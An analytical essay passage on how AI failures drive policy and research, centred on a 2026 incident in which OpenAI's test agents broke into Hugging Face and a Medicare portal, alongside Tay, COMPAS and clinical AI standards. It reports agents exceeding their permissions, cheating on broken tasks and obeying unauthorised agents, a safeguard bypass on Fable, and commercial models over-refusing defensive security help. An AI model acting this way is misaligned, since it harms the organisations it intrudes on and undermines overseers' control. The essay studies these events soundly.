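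In early June Trump ordered the government to protect its networks against AI-powered attacks and create a process for testing advanced models. His order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, made collaboration with private companies official policy. Companies could give the government access to a model 30 days before release, but the order explicitly did not authorise compulsory licensing.

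Later that week the government went much further and put temporary export controls on Mythos and on Fable, a public version with more safeguards, after Amazon found a way round some of Fable's protections. Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone, including its own staff, until the government lifted the controls two weeks later. This was the most forceful federal action against an AI developer that summer, and it came before the breach.

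The main proposals in Congress also had precedents. On 4 June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. In *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, Trahan was already complaining that no independent auditors checked developers' safety claims and that no agency had clear authority to step in. Senator Mark Warner had proposed compulsory testing by the National Security Agency before OpenAI's disclosure, and afterwards he cited the breach as the reason it was needed, just as Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs do. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after the disclosure, so it seems unlikely that they started from nothing.

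The effects of later events are harder to separate from those of the breach. On 30 July Anthropic said that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August, and Google confirmed three on 18 September. A series of technology outages in mid-November raised public concern again, although the government found no sign of a cyberattack. The outages came too late to influence the accord of 29 September. But a critic could fairly argue that the accord was a response to all the disclosures since July and would have appeared even if Hugging Face had not been breached.

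But several of the later incidents had happened some time before they came to light. Google's agents had broken into the three companies in May, and OpenAI's had entered the Medicare portal in June. Anthropic found its cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs and announced them nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. It probably would not have searched so thoroughly then without the breach. Some of the apparent rival causes were therefore partly effects of the breach, though Google disclosed its cases only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them.

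The wording of the accord also suggests that the breach had some influence. The companies agreed to controls that would keep models from accessing digital systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The June order had dealt mainly with attackers who might use AI. By the autumn, officials were also trying to stop developers' own models from breaking into systems, the danger that the breach and later disclosures had exposed.

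The breach probably most affected OpenAI's own practices and the states' legal action, which is largely about the breach. OpenAI, though, attributes its stronger safeguards to both the breach and the abilities of its coming Astra model. The breach may have brought the accord forward and shaped part of it. It had little to do with the basic ideas in the bills, but it gave their sponsors a well-known example.

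### Whether warning shots lead to regulation

Some AI security experts had said for years that only a real incident, a "Three Mile Island for AI", would make governments act. They argue that loss of control over AI sounds like science fiction until it happens, and that a concrete case gives officials a reason to regulate and political cover for doing so. After the disclosure, Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the UK government's AI Security Institute, called the breach a clear warning shot, and OpenAI later used the same words.

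Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, made a more cautious version of the argument. He doubted that the breach alone would lead to regulation, but thought it mattered because it came only months after Mythos had alarmed the same officials. Kingdon found something similar about crises in general, and the events of 2026 fit this pattern better than they fit the idea of one decisive shock.

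Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, argues that people who want AI regulation should not count on a shock at all. He gives several reasons, and the breach bears out some of them better than others:

- Near misses do not attract enough political attention. The breach is evidence against this, since it did little lasting damage and still led to two bipartisan proposals within two days.
- People may not realise in time that AI caused the harm. This nearly happened at Hugging Face, which could see an intrusion but not whose agents were behind it. At the Medicare portal it did happen, for three months.
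- A shock may push policy in the wrong direction. Leicht compares this to the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France completed in the 1930s and that the German army went around in 1940.
- Only the first shock has its full effect, because by the second one politicians have already taken sides. If Mythos was the first, the breach arrived when officials had already settled on voluntary testing.

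The most serious of these dangers is misreading the breach. Lieu and Moran's bill concentrates on the ability to shut a model down, yet OpenAI was slow to discover what was happening and had no trouble stopping the tests once it knew. Its security alert came on 19 July, about eight days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems, and one of its teams had seen warning signs in late May. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it uses now would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, similarly said that lawmakers should require monitoring and that today's systems can still be shut down. The bill's supporters can reasonably reply that they are preparing for later systems that may resist shutdown, but then the breach is weaker evidence for their proposal than they suggest.

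The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bipartisan bill from Mike Lawler and Josh Gottheimer, comes closer to addressing what went wrong. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for tracking agents, monitoring them in real time and withdrawing their access. The standards would help only if they covered tests inside a laboratory as well as customer products. Wallich pointed out that most existing AI regulation does not apply to models that developers run internally.

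People also found support in the breach for policies they already favoured, even when those policies conflicted. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the incident showed the need for open models without restrictions, because commercial models had refused to analyse the attack and his company had turned to a Chinese one. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, concluded that the United States should support competitive open models of its own. Robert Trager at Oxford expected governments to restrict open models. Hutchins thought the announcement was mainly publicity.

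Others think a shock isn't necessary. The Option Space notes that governments agreed to treaties on Antarctica and outer space before any major disaster there. In AI, the European Union adopted its AI Act and California its law on advanced models without an incident like the breach. Leicht warns that people who wait for a better moment may never get one. These treaties and laws show that governments can act without a shock, but not that legislation would pass soon enough under a government opposed to it.

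It is too early to say that this shock has failed to produce legislation. Four and a half months passed between the disclosure and the December deadlines, and Congress needed almost four times as long to legislate after the Exxon Valdez spill. The accord could close the policy window sooner if lawmakers come to feel that the companies are already dealing with the problem. It could also keep the window open, because every missed deadline would make the news.

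### Over-correction and the advantage of large firms

The main objection to stricter rules is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that cover them to suit themselves. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, had argued before the breach that leading laboratories wanted complicated safety rules that only they could afford to follow. He accused Anthropic of using fear to get such rules.

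Part of the charge is true because rules with fixed costs favour large firms, whatever their authors intend. If an audit costs $5 million a year, that is 0.1 per cent of the budget for a company that spends $5 billion on its models, but 5 per cent for one that spends $100 million.

Supporters of the bills reply that the audits and shutdown duties would apply only to developers of the most powerful models, so a start-up that builds an ordinary product would have no audit to pay for. This argument holds as long as lawmakers base the threshold on what a model can do and raise it as those abilities become common. A smaller company that catches up with the leaders would still have to pay, but its model would then be about as dangerous as theirs.

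Large firms could also benefit from the voluntary accord. They set their own minimum standards and hire their own auditors, so they can claim government approval for controls that may be undemanding. Sacks's argument addresses only capture that makes rules too strict, but capture can also make them too weak.

A federal power to halt models could lead to over-correction if officials used it carelessly. The June export controls are the closest thing to a test of such a power. They cut off every user from two models for two weeks because of a weakness that Anthropic could repair. Neither the government nor Anthropic has published an estimate of what users lost or what harm the shutdown prevented, so it is impossible to say whether it was worthwhile. As with kill switches for trading like Knight's, much depends on whether officials can stop the faulty part without cutting off everyone who relies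 on the rest.

Stronger safeguards inside the models can also do harm. Hugging Face's staff needed help with an attack in progress, and commercial models refused because requests to analyse an attack look much like requests to prepare one. The House subcommittee raised this problem in its letter to OpenAI, along with its concern that the company had failed to control its agents. If developers respond to the breach by making models refuse more security work, they will hinder defenders too. Giving verified defenders access would be a narrower measure.

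By early December, however, the United States had adopted nothing that could easily be called an over-correction. The companies' pauses were limited, the accord was voluntary, and Congress had passed no bill. Australia's planned penalties could prove excessive or sensible, depending on details the government had not yet written.

Researchers have also been able to learn from the breach. OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour. Microsoft released much less about Tay. The lawsuits could make companies less open next time, since OpenAI disclosed the breach itself and is now defending itself in court. But California's complaint is partly about secrecy. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details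 of all the incidents it knew about (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If a court penalises the company for withholding information and not for disclosing the breach, other developers will have a stronger reason to report failures early.

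## How failures redirect research

A failure can change what researchers work on by giving them access to new evidence. METR and Redwood Research could investigate the July breach because OpenAI brought them in to study what its models had done. A failure can also give a vague problem a name and an example, persuade funders to pay for work on it, or lead companies to create jobs for people who do that work. Regulators may also respond by requiring data that researchers then use. Waymo's researchers, for instance, have compared its cars with human drivers using crash reports that federal officials began requiring in 2021, although Herzberg's death was at most one reason for that requirement.

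A name for a failure is the easiest of these effects to find because later papers use it, but it is also the weakest evidence that researchers changed direction.

### A class of harm named after Tay

By 2021 developers were training neural-network chatbots on huge collections of online conversations, and research groups had to decide which were safe to release. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) sorts the harm such chatbots can do into three classes. One is named after Tay and another after ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that reflected users' statements back to them.

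| Class | What the chatbot does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instigator (Tay) effect | Produces harmful content itself | Tay tweeted that feminists should burn in hell |
| Yea-sayer (ELIZA) effect | Agrees with something harmful that a user said, or replies badly to it | Told that women exaggerate their problems at work, Microsoft's Zo answered "Heck women" |
| Impostor effect | Gives unsafe advice when somebody's safety depends on it | Asked how many drinks were safe with an opioid painkiller, Siri set an alarm |

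The distinction is useful because the classes need different remedies. Dinan and colleagues cite an experiment in which a chatbot trained on filtered data was less offensive but still responded inappropriately when users abused it. "I agree with you" is harmless on its own but can be harmful as a reply, so a developer cannot prevent yea-saying by removing bad sentences from the training data. Zo had the same weakness: its filter kept it from discussing politics and religion, the subjects that had embarrassed Microsoft, but it still went along with a user's contempt for women.

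Tay is an imperfect fit for the class named after it, because many of its worst tweets were copies of text that users had told it to repeat. This is close to the parroting that the paper associates with ELIZA. The paper takes its Tay example from a CNET news story and cites an ethics article for the history, and it could hardly have done more because Microsoft never released the logs.

Later authors mostly cite Tay as a label for systems that instigate harm, and the three classes would work just as well without it. *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) calls Tay one of the first and best-known cases of such a system, and notes that the three classes had already inspired further work. *Towards Explainable and Safe Conversational Agents for Mental Health* (2023) applies the classes to chatbots for people in distress. For these users, a yea-sayer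 could be the most dangerous kind because it might agree with a hint of self-harm. The survey also says that Tay turned racist "after learning from the internet", which nobody outside Microsoft has established.

### Whether Tay started the work on abusive chatbots

Research on abuse in conversations with computers began more than ten years before Tay. Antonella De Angeli, Sheryl Brahnam and others held workshops on the subject in 2005 and 2006, and De Angeli and Brahnam published a study of hostile and sexual messages to a chatbot in 2008. This work examined what people said to machines. The machines' replies were less of a puzzle at the time, because programmers had written most of them by hand.

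Work on detecting hate speech on social media was also growing before Tay. A 2018 survey by Paula Fortuna and Sérgio Nunes found few computer science papers on it before 2014 and a rising number from then on. The neural chatbots that made offensive replies hard to predict date from 2015, within about a year of Tay, the most famous example of the problem.

Tay does not seem to have redirected many researchers. Five years later, Dinan and colleagues still found notably less work on offensive language in dialogue than on social media, and most of the dialogue work looked for keywords in what users typed. Several of the early studies they list came out of the Alexa Prize, a competition Amazon announced in September 2016. It gave university teams money and, more unusually, members of the public to talk to their chatbots. With thousands of strangers using their chatbots, these teams had to deal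 with abuse whether or not they had heard of Tay.

The paper's reasons for urgency are growing public attention to responsible research and the AI regulation that the European Commission had just proposed. It also mentions Luda, a South Korean chatbot that its maker withdrew in January 2021 after offensive remarks.

Tay more plausibly influenced how researchers test chatbots. Emily Dinan and others paid people to try to provoke offensive replies, then trained models on the results. 4chan users had provoked Tay in roughly the same way. But the idea also came from computer security, where teams have long hired people to attack their own systems.

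### COMPAS and the dispute over fairness

The effect of a failure on research is easier to date for COMPAS, software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. It had been in use for more than a decade when the news organisation ProPublica published its investigation *Machine Bias* on 23 May 2016. Julia Angwin and her colleagues had compared the scores of more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida, with records of new charges against them over the next two years.

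| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share labelled higher risk among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Share labelled lower risk among those who did reoffend | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share who reoffended among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company behind it, replied in July that a "higher risk" label meant nearly the same thing for Black and white defendants, since about six in ten people in each group who received it went on to reoffend. This is a simple version of calibration, the requirement that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate regardless of group. Both sides' figures were correct, but nobody had yet explained to the public why a calibrated score could have such unequal error rates.

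The reason is arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend, *t* the share of those reoffenders whom the software flags, and *v* the share of flagged people who do reoffend. Correct flags then make up *pt* of the group, and wrong flags make up *pt*(1 − *v*)/*v*. Dividing the wrong flags by the share who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

false positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × *t*.

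If *v* and *t* are the same for two groups but *p* is not, the false positive rates have to differ. Take two groups of 1,000 people, with *v* and *t* both at 60 per cent:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders whom the software flags | 300 | 120 |
| Everyone whom the software flags | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged people who do not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500 = 40% | 80 of 800 = 10% |

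Someone in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get the label as someone in group B who will not reoffend. A developer can shift the inequality to *v* or *t* but cannot remove it unless the two groups reoffend at the same rate or the software never makes a mistake.

In Broward County, the recorded rates of reoffending were about 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. If a score had the same positive predictive value and true positive rate for both groups, that difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, so a large part of the gap that ProPublica found would have appeared with any imperfect score that met those two conditions. This does not show that COMPAS was fair, because the records count charges, not crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for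 the same conduct, the recorded rates are biased before any software uses them.

Choosing between Northpointe's and ProPublica's measures of fairness is a moral question. Northpointe's measure suits a judge, who needs a score to mean the same thing for every defendant, while ProPublica's suits a defendant who would not have reoffended and wants to know the chance of being jailed by mistake.

### How quickly the papers followed

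Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan posted a general proof on 19 September 2016, less than four months after ProPublica's article. Alexandra Chouldechova posted the formula above on 24 October and tested it on ProPublica's data. Both papers discuss the COMPAS dispute. In January 2017, Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues used the same data to estimate that equalising false positive rates while detaining the same number of people would raise violent crime by about 7 per cent.

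The response to ProPublica's article is a clearer example of redirected research than anything about Tay. Within months, new papers addressed the specific conflict the article had exposed. Anyone could check them because ProPublica had published its data and code.

Research on algorithmic fairness was under way before ProPublica's article on COMPAS. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had proposed a mathematical definition of fair classification in 2011, and a yearly workshop on fairness in machine learning had begun in 2014. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro defined fairness by equal error rates in a paper for a conference whose deadline was 20 May 2016, three days before the article. Ben Hutchinson and Margaret Mitchell later showed that researchers on educational testing had worked through many of the same conflicting definitions in the 1960s and 1970s, then largely lost interest. Somebody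 would probably have proved the impossibility result within a few years without COMPAS, but the case brought the proof forward and gave people outside the field a reason to care about it.

Publication counts are consistent with this but cannot establish it. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2023, the number of papers accepted at FAccT, a leading conference on fairness and accountability in computing, rose tenfold between 2018 and 2022. Over the same period, papers accepted at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, rose about 2.6 times, from 1,011 to 2,672. But FAccT first met in 2018, after the COMPAS article, so there is no earlier count to compare. A new conference also attracts papers that would otherwise have appeared elsewhere, and many FAccT papers concerned hiring, face recognition or language models. Counting papers that mention COMPAS would be unreliable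 too, because some authors only wanted a convenient dataset.

### Reporting standards in clinical AI

Medical researchers have responded to weak evidence about AI by writing reporting standards, which are checklists of what a published study should disclose. The stated reasons for these standards are more general than notorious failures such as Watson for Oncology or Epic's sepsis model, and work on each standard began before the sepsis study of June 2021.

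| Standard | What it covers | Main reason given | Work announced | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONSORT-AI | Clinical trials of AI | Trials left out details needed to judge an AI system | 2019 | 2020 |
| DECIDE-AI | First small-scale use with real patients | Few systems that did well on stored data had been shown to help patients | February 2021 | 2022 |
| TRIPOD+AI | Studies that develop or test prediction models | Incomplete reporting, and new methods since the 2015 version | 2019 | 2024 |

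DECIDE-AI comes closest to responding to deployment failures. It calls for information on how often clinicians followed the software's advice, what errors occurred and how the system fitted into their work, the same areas where problems arose at Cedars-Sinai and in Pittsburgh. It follows the model used for drugs and surgery, where small early studies come before large trials, and is based on agreement reached by surveying experts from many countries.

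Many ordinary failures together seem to have mattered more than any famous one. By early 2021 Laure Wynants and colleagues had reviewed 232 models for diagnosing Covid-19 or predicting its course, and judged only two of them promising. Gary Collins, who led the work on TRIPOD+AI, was one of the reviewers. Unlike a single failure, a review like this can show that a fault is common, because it counts the studies with and without it.

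However, a checklist for published studies affects only companies and researchers that publish. Epic sold its sepsis model to hundreds of hospitals without having to publish a study, so better reporting standards would not have forced it to disclose anything. They would have helped the outsiders who tested the model, but those outsiders were already reporting their methods well.

### What laboratories and funders changed after the July 2026 breach

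OpenAI announced the clearest changes in research. After the breach, it moved an unspecified number of staff to security, safety and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). In August it said it was expanding three lines of alignment research, which aim to make models stop or ask for help instead of cheating when a task is broken, distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority to give them, and keep to their original task and permissions over long periods. Each corresponds to something OpenAI's agents did wrong in July.

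OpenAI has given more than one account of why it acted. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives two causes: the breach, and early evidence that its coming Astra model might cross the company's highest threshold for hacking ability. Company representatives told journalists that the measures were not a direct response to the breach, and pointed to Astra and the general pace of progress, according to *OpenAI запроваджує нові запобіжні заходи після витоку даних Hugging Face* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report. Either explanation benefits OpenAI, since crediting the breach shows that it learned from a mistake and crediting Astra suggests that it would have acted anyway.

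Astra's abilities could by themselves explain the stricter security and the wider monitoring. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and it then extended monitoring to every use of that model with tools. It estimates that the wider monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. The research into which other agents a model should trust looks like a lesson from what happened in July, because greater ability explains it much less well.

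Even so, the ideas were not new. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. OpenAI illustrates it with a boat-racing program from about ten years ago that circled to collect the same targets instead of finishing the course. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues, put reward hacking on a research agenda in June 2016. OpenAI describes its response as speeding up existing work.

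The breach also seems to have led OpenAI to bring in more outside researchers, though competition with Anthropic over access was another reason. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that will assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. This access could matter more than a grant to researchers who normally see only finished products.

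Other announcements are harder to connect with new research. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that Nvidia and dozens of other companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July to develop open-source AI tools for cyber defence. Days earlier, many of the same companies had signed a letter urging the US government not to ban models with downloadable weights. The alliance was clearly timed in response to the breach, but it also helped its members argue that open models make people safer. Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, but the request shows only what a victim wanted.

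On 24 August, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered researchers credits worth up to $50,000. One suggested topic was how to improve models' defensive skills more than their offensive ones. The laboratory presented the grants as a follow-up to its own release of open-weight models, which raises the same question independently of the breach involving OpenAI's agents, so the timing alone does not show that the breach prompted the grants.

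The largest funding also began before the breach. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving gave Redwood Research $36 million in November 2025, eight months before the breach, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. By September 2026 Coefficient had already spent more than twice as much as in all of 2025, though that total includes global health and animal welfare. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that safety organisations like Redwood would not exist without philanthropy. Much of the expected growth in giving depends on whether Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public, which would make some of their employees and investors rich enough to give away billions.

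At least in the first few months, the breach had less effect on funding than funding had on how researchers studied the breach. Redwood could investigate in August because a funder had decided years earlier that such an organisation would be needed.

### A change of direction without an incident

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, announced that it was giving up full explanation as its main goal and would concentrate on safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Readers might well see this as an effect of the July breach, because it came less than five months later, at a company that had found similar break-ins by its own models, and one of its aims is better monitoring.

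In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey gave laboratory results as the reasons for the team's priorities. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely had proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into ordinary text was working well enough for Anthropic to build monitors on it. Lindsey added that these tools were not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

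In March 2025, more than a year before the breach, Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders after disappointing tests. Sparse autoencoders are a leading method for breaking a model's activity into meaningful parts. The breach may have made short-term results look more valuable to Anthropic, but its team would have had good reasons for the change without it. Researchers rarely need an accident to make them drop a method that has stopped producing results.

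### Crowding around the last visible failure

The main risk when a failure redirects research is that researchers will concentrate on whatever failed most recently and visibly. In the case of COMPAS, the Broward County records became one of the most widely used datasets in research on fair algorithms, and many researchers tested new methods on them without much interest in criminal justice. They had been using the data for three years when Matias Barenstein found in 2019 that ProPublica had made a mistake in preparing it, which raised the apparent rate of reoffending from about 36 to 45 per cent. Michelle Bao and colleagues argued in 2021 that such datasets make poor benchmarks anyway, because a better score on them is weak evidence that courts treat people more fairly.

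Collections of incidents should make researchers less dependent on any single case. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, classified 499 incidents by hand. Most arose from how people used the systems, including malicious use, and harmed someone other than the user. The study therefore recommends measures such as public disclosure and education, which researchers thinking only of Tay or the July breach might not have considered.

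But a collection of incidents can also reproduce the bias toward single events on a larger scale. Li and colleagues point out that both of their databases define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up gradually, such as the loss of human creativity and critical thinking, rarely appear. Researchers who chose their problems only from incident reports would miss most of these harms.

Developers may also need usable guidance more than the attention another notorious failure would bring. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), Gao, Zahedi and colleagues interviewed 16 people who build software on top of existing AI models, surveyed 86 and compared their concerns with 874 recorded incidents. Most of the developers were well aware of how AI can fail, but their precautions were often inadequate, especially when they were choosing a model. Their biggest difficulty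 was a shortage of usable guidance.

A concrete case can make a vague problem tractable, which is the best reply to the worry about crowding. People had argued for decades about what makes a test or a score fair. COMPAS gave them two precise claims about the same 7,000 people, and within four months mathematicians had shown why both could be true. Tay was less useful to researchers, mainly because it left them an anecdote and no data.

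Having many researchers work on one failure is also less wasteful when they study the general fault rather than the particular event. The impossibility result applies to any score for any two groups that differ in how often the outcome occurs, so it has been useful in lending and medicine as well as in the courts. Research that only taught models not to repeat what OpenAI's agents did in July would be worth much less. OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may not resemble this one and says its priority is general techniques, but two of its three expanded lines of work, on trusting other agents and on staying within a task, closely follow the events of July.
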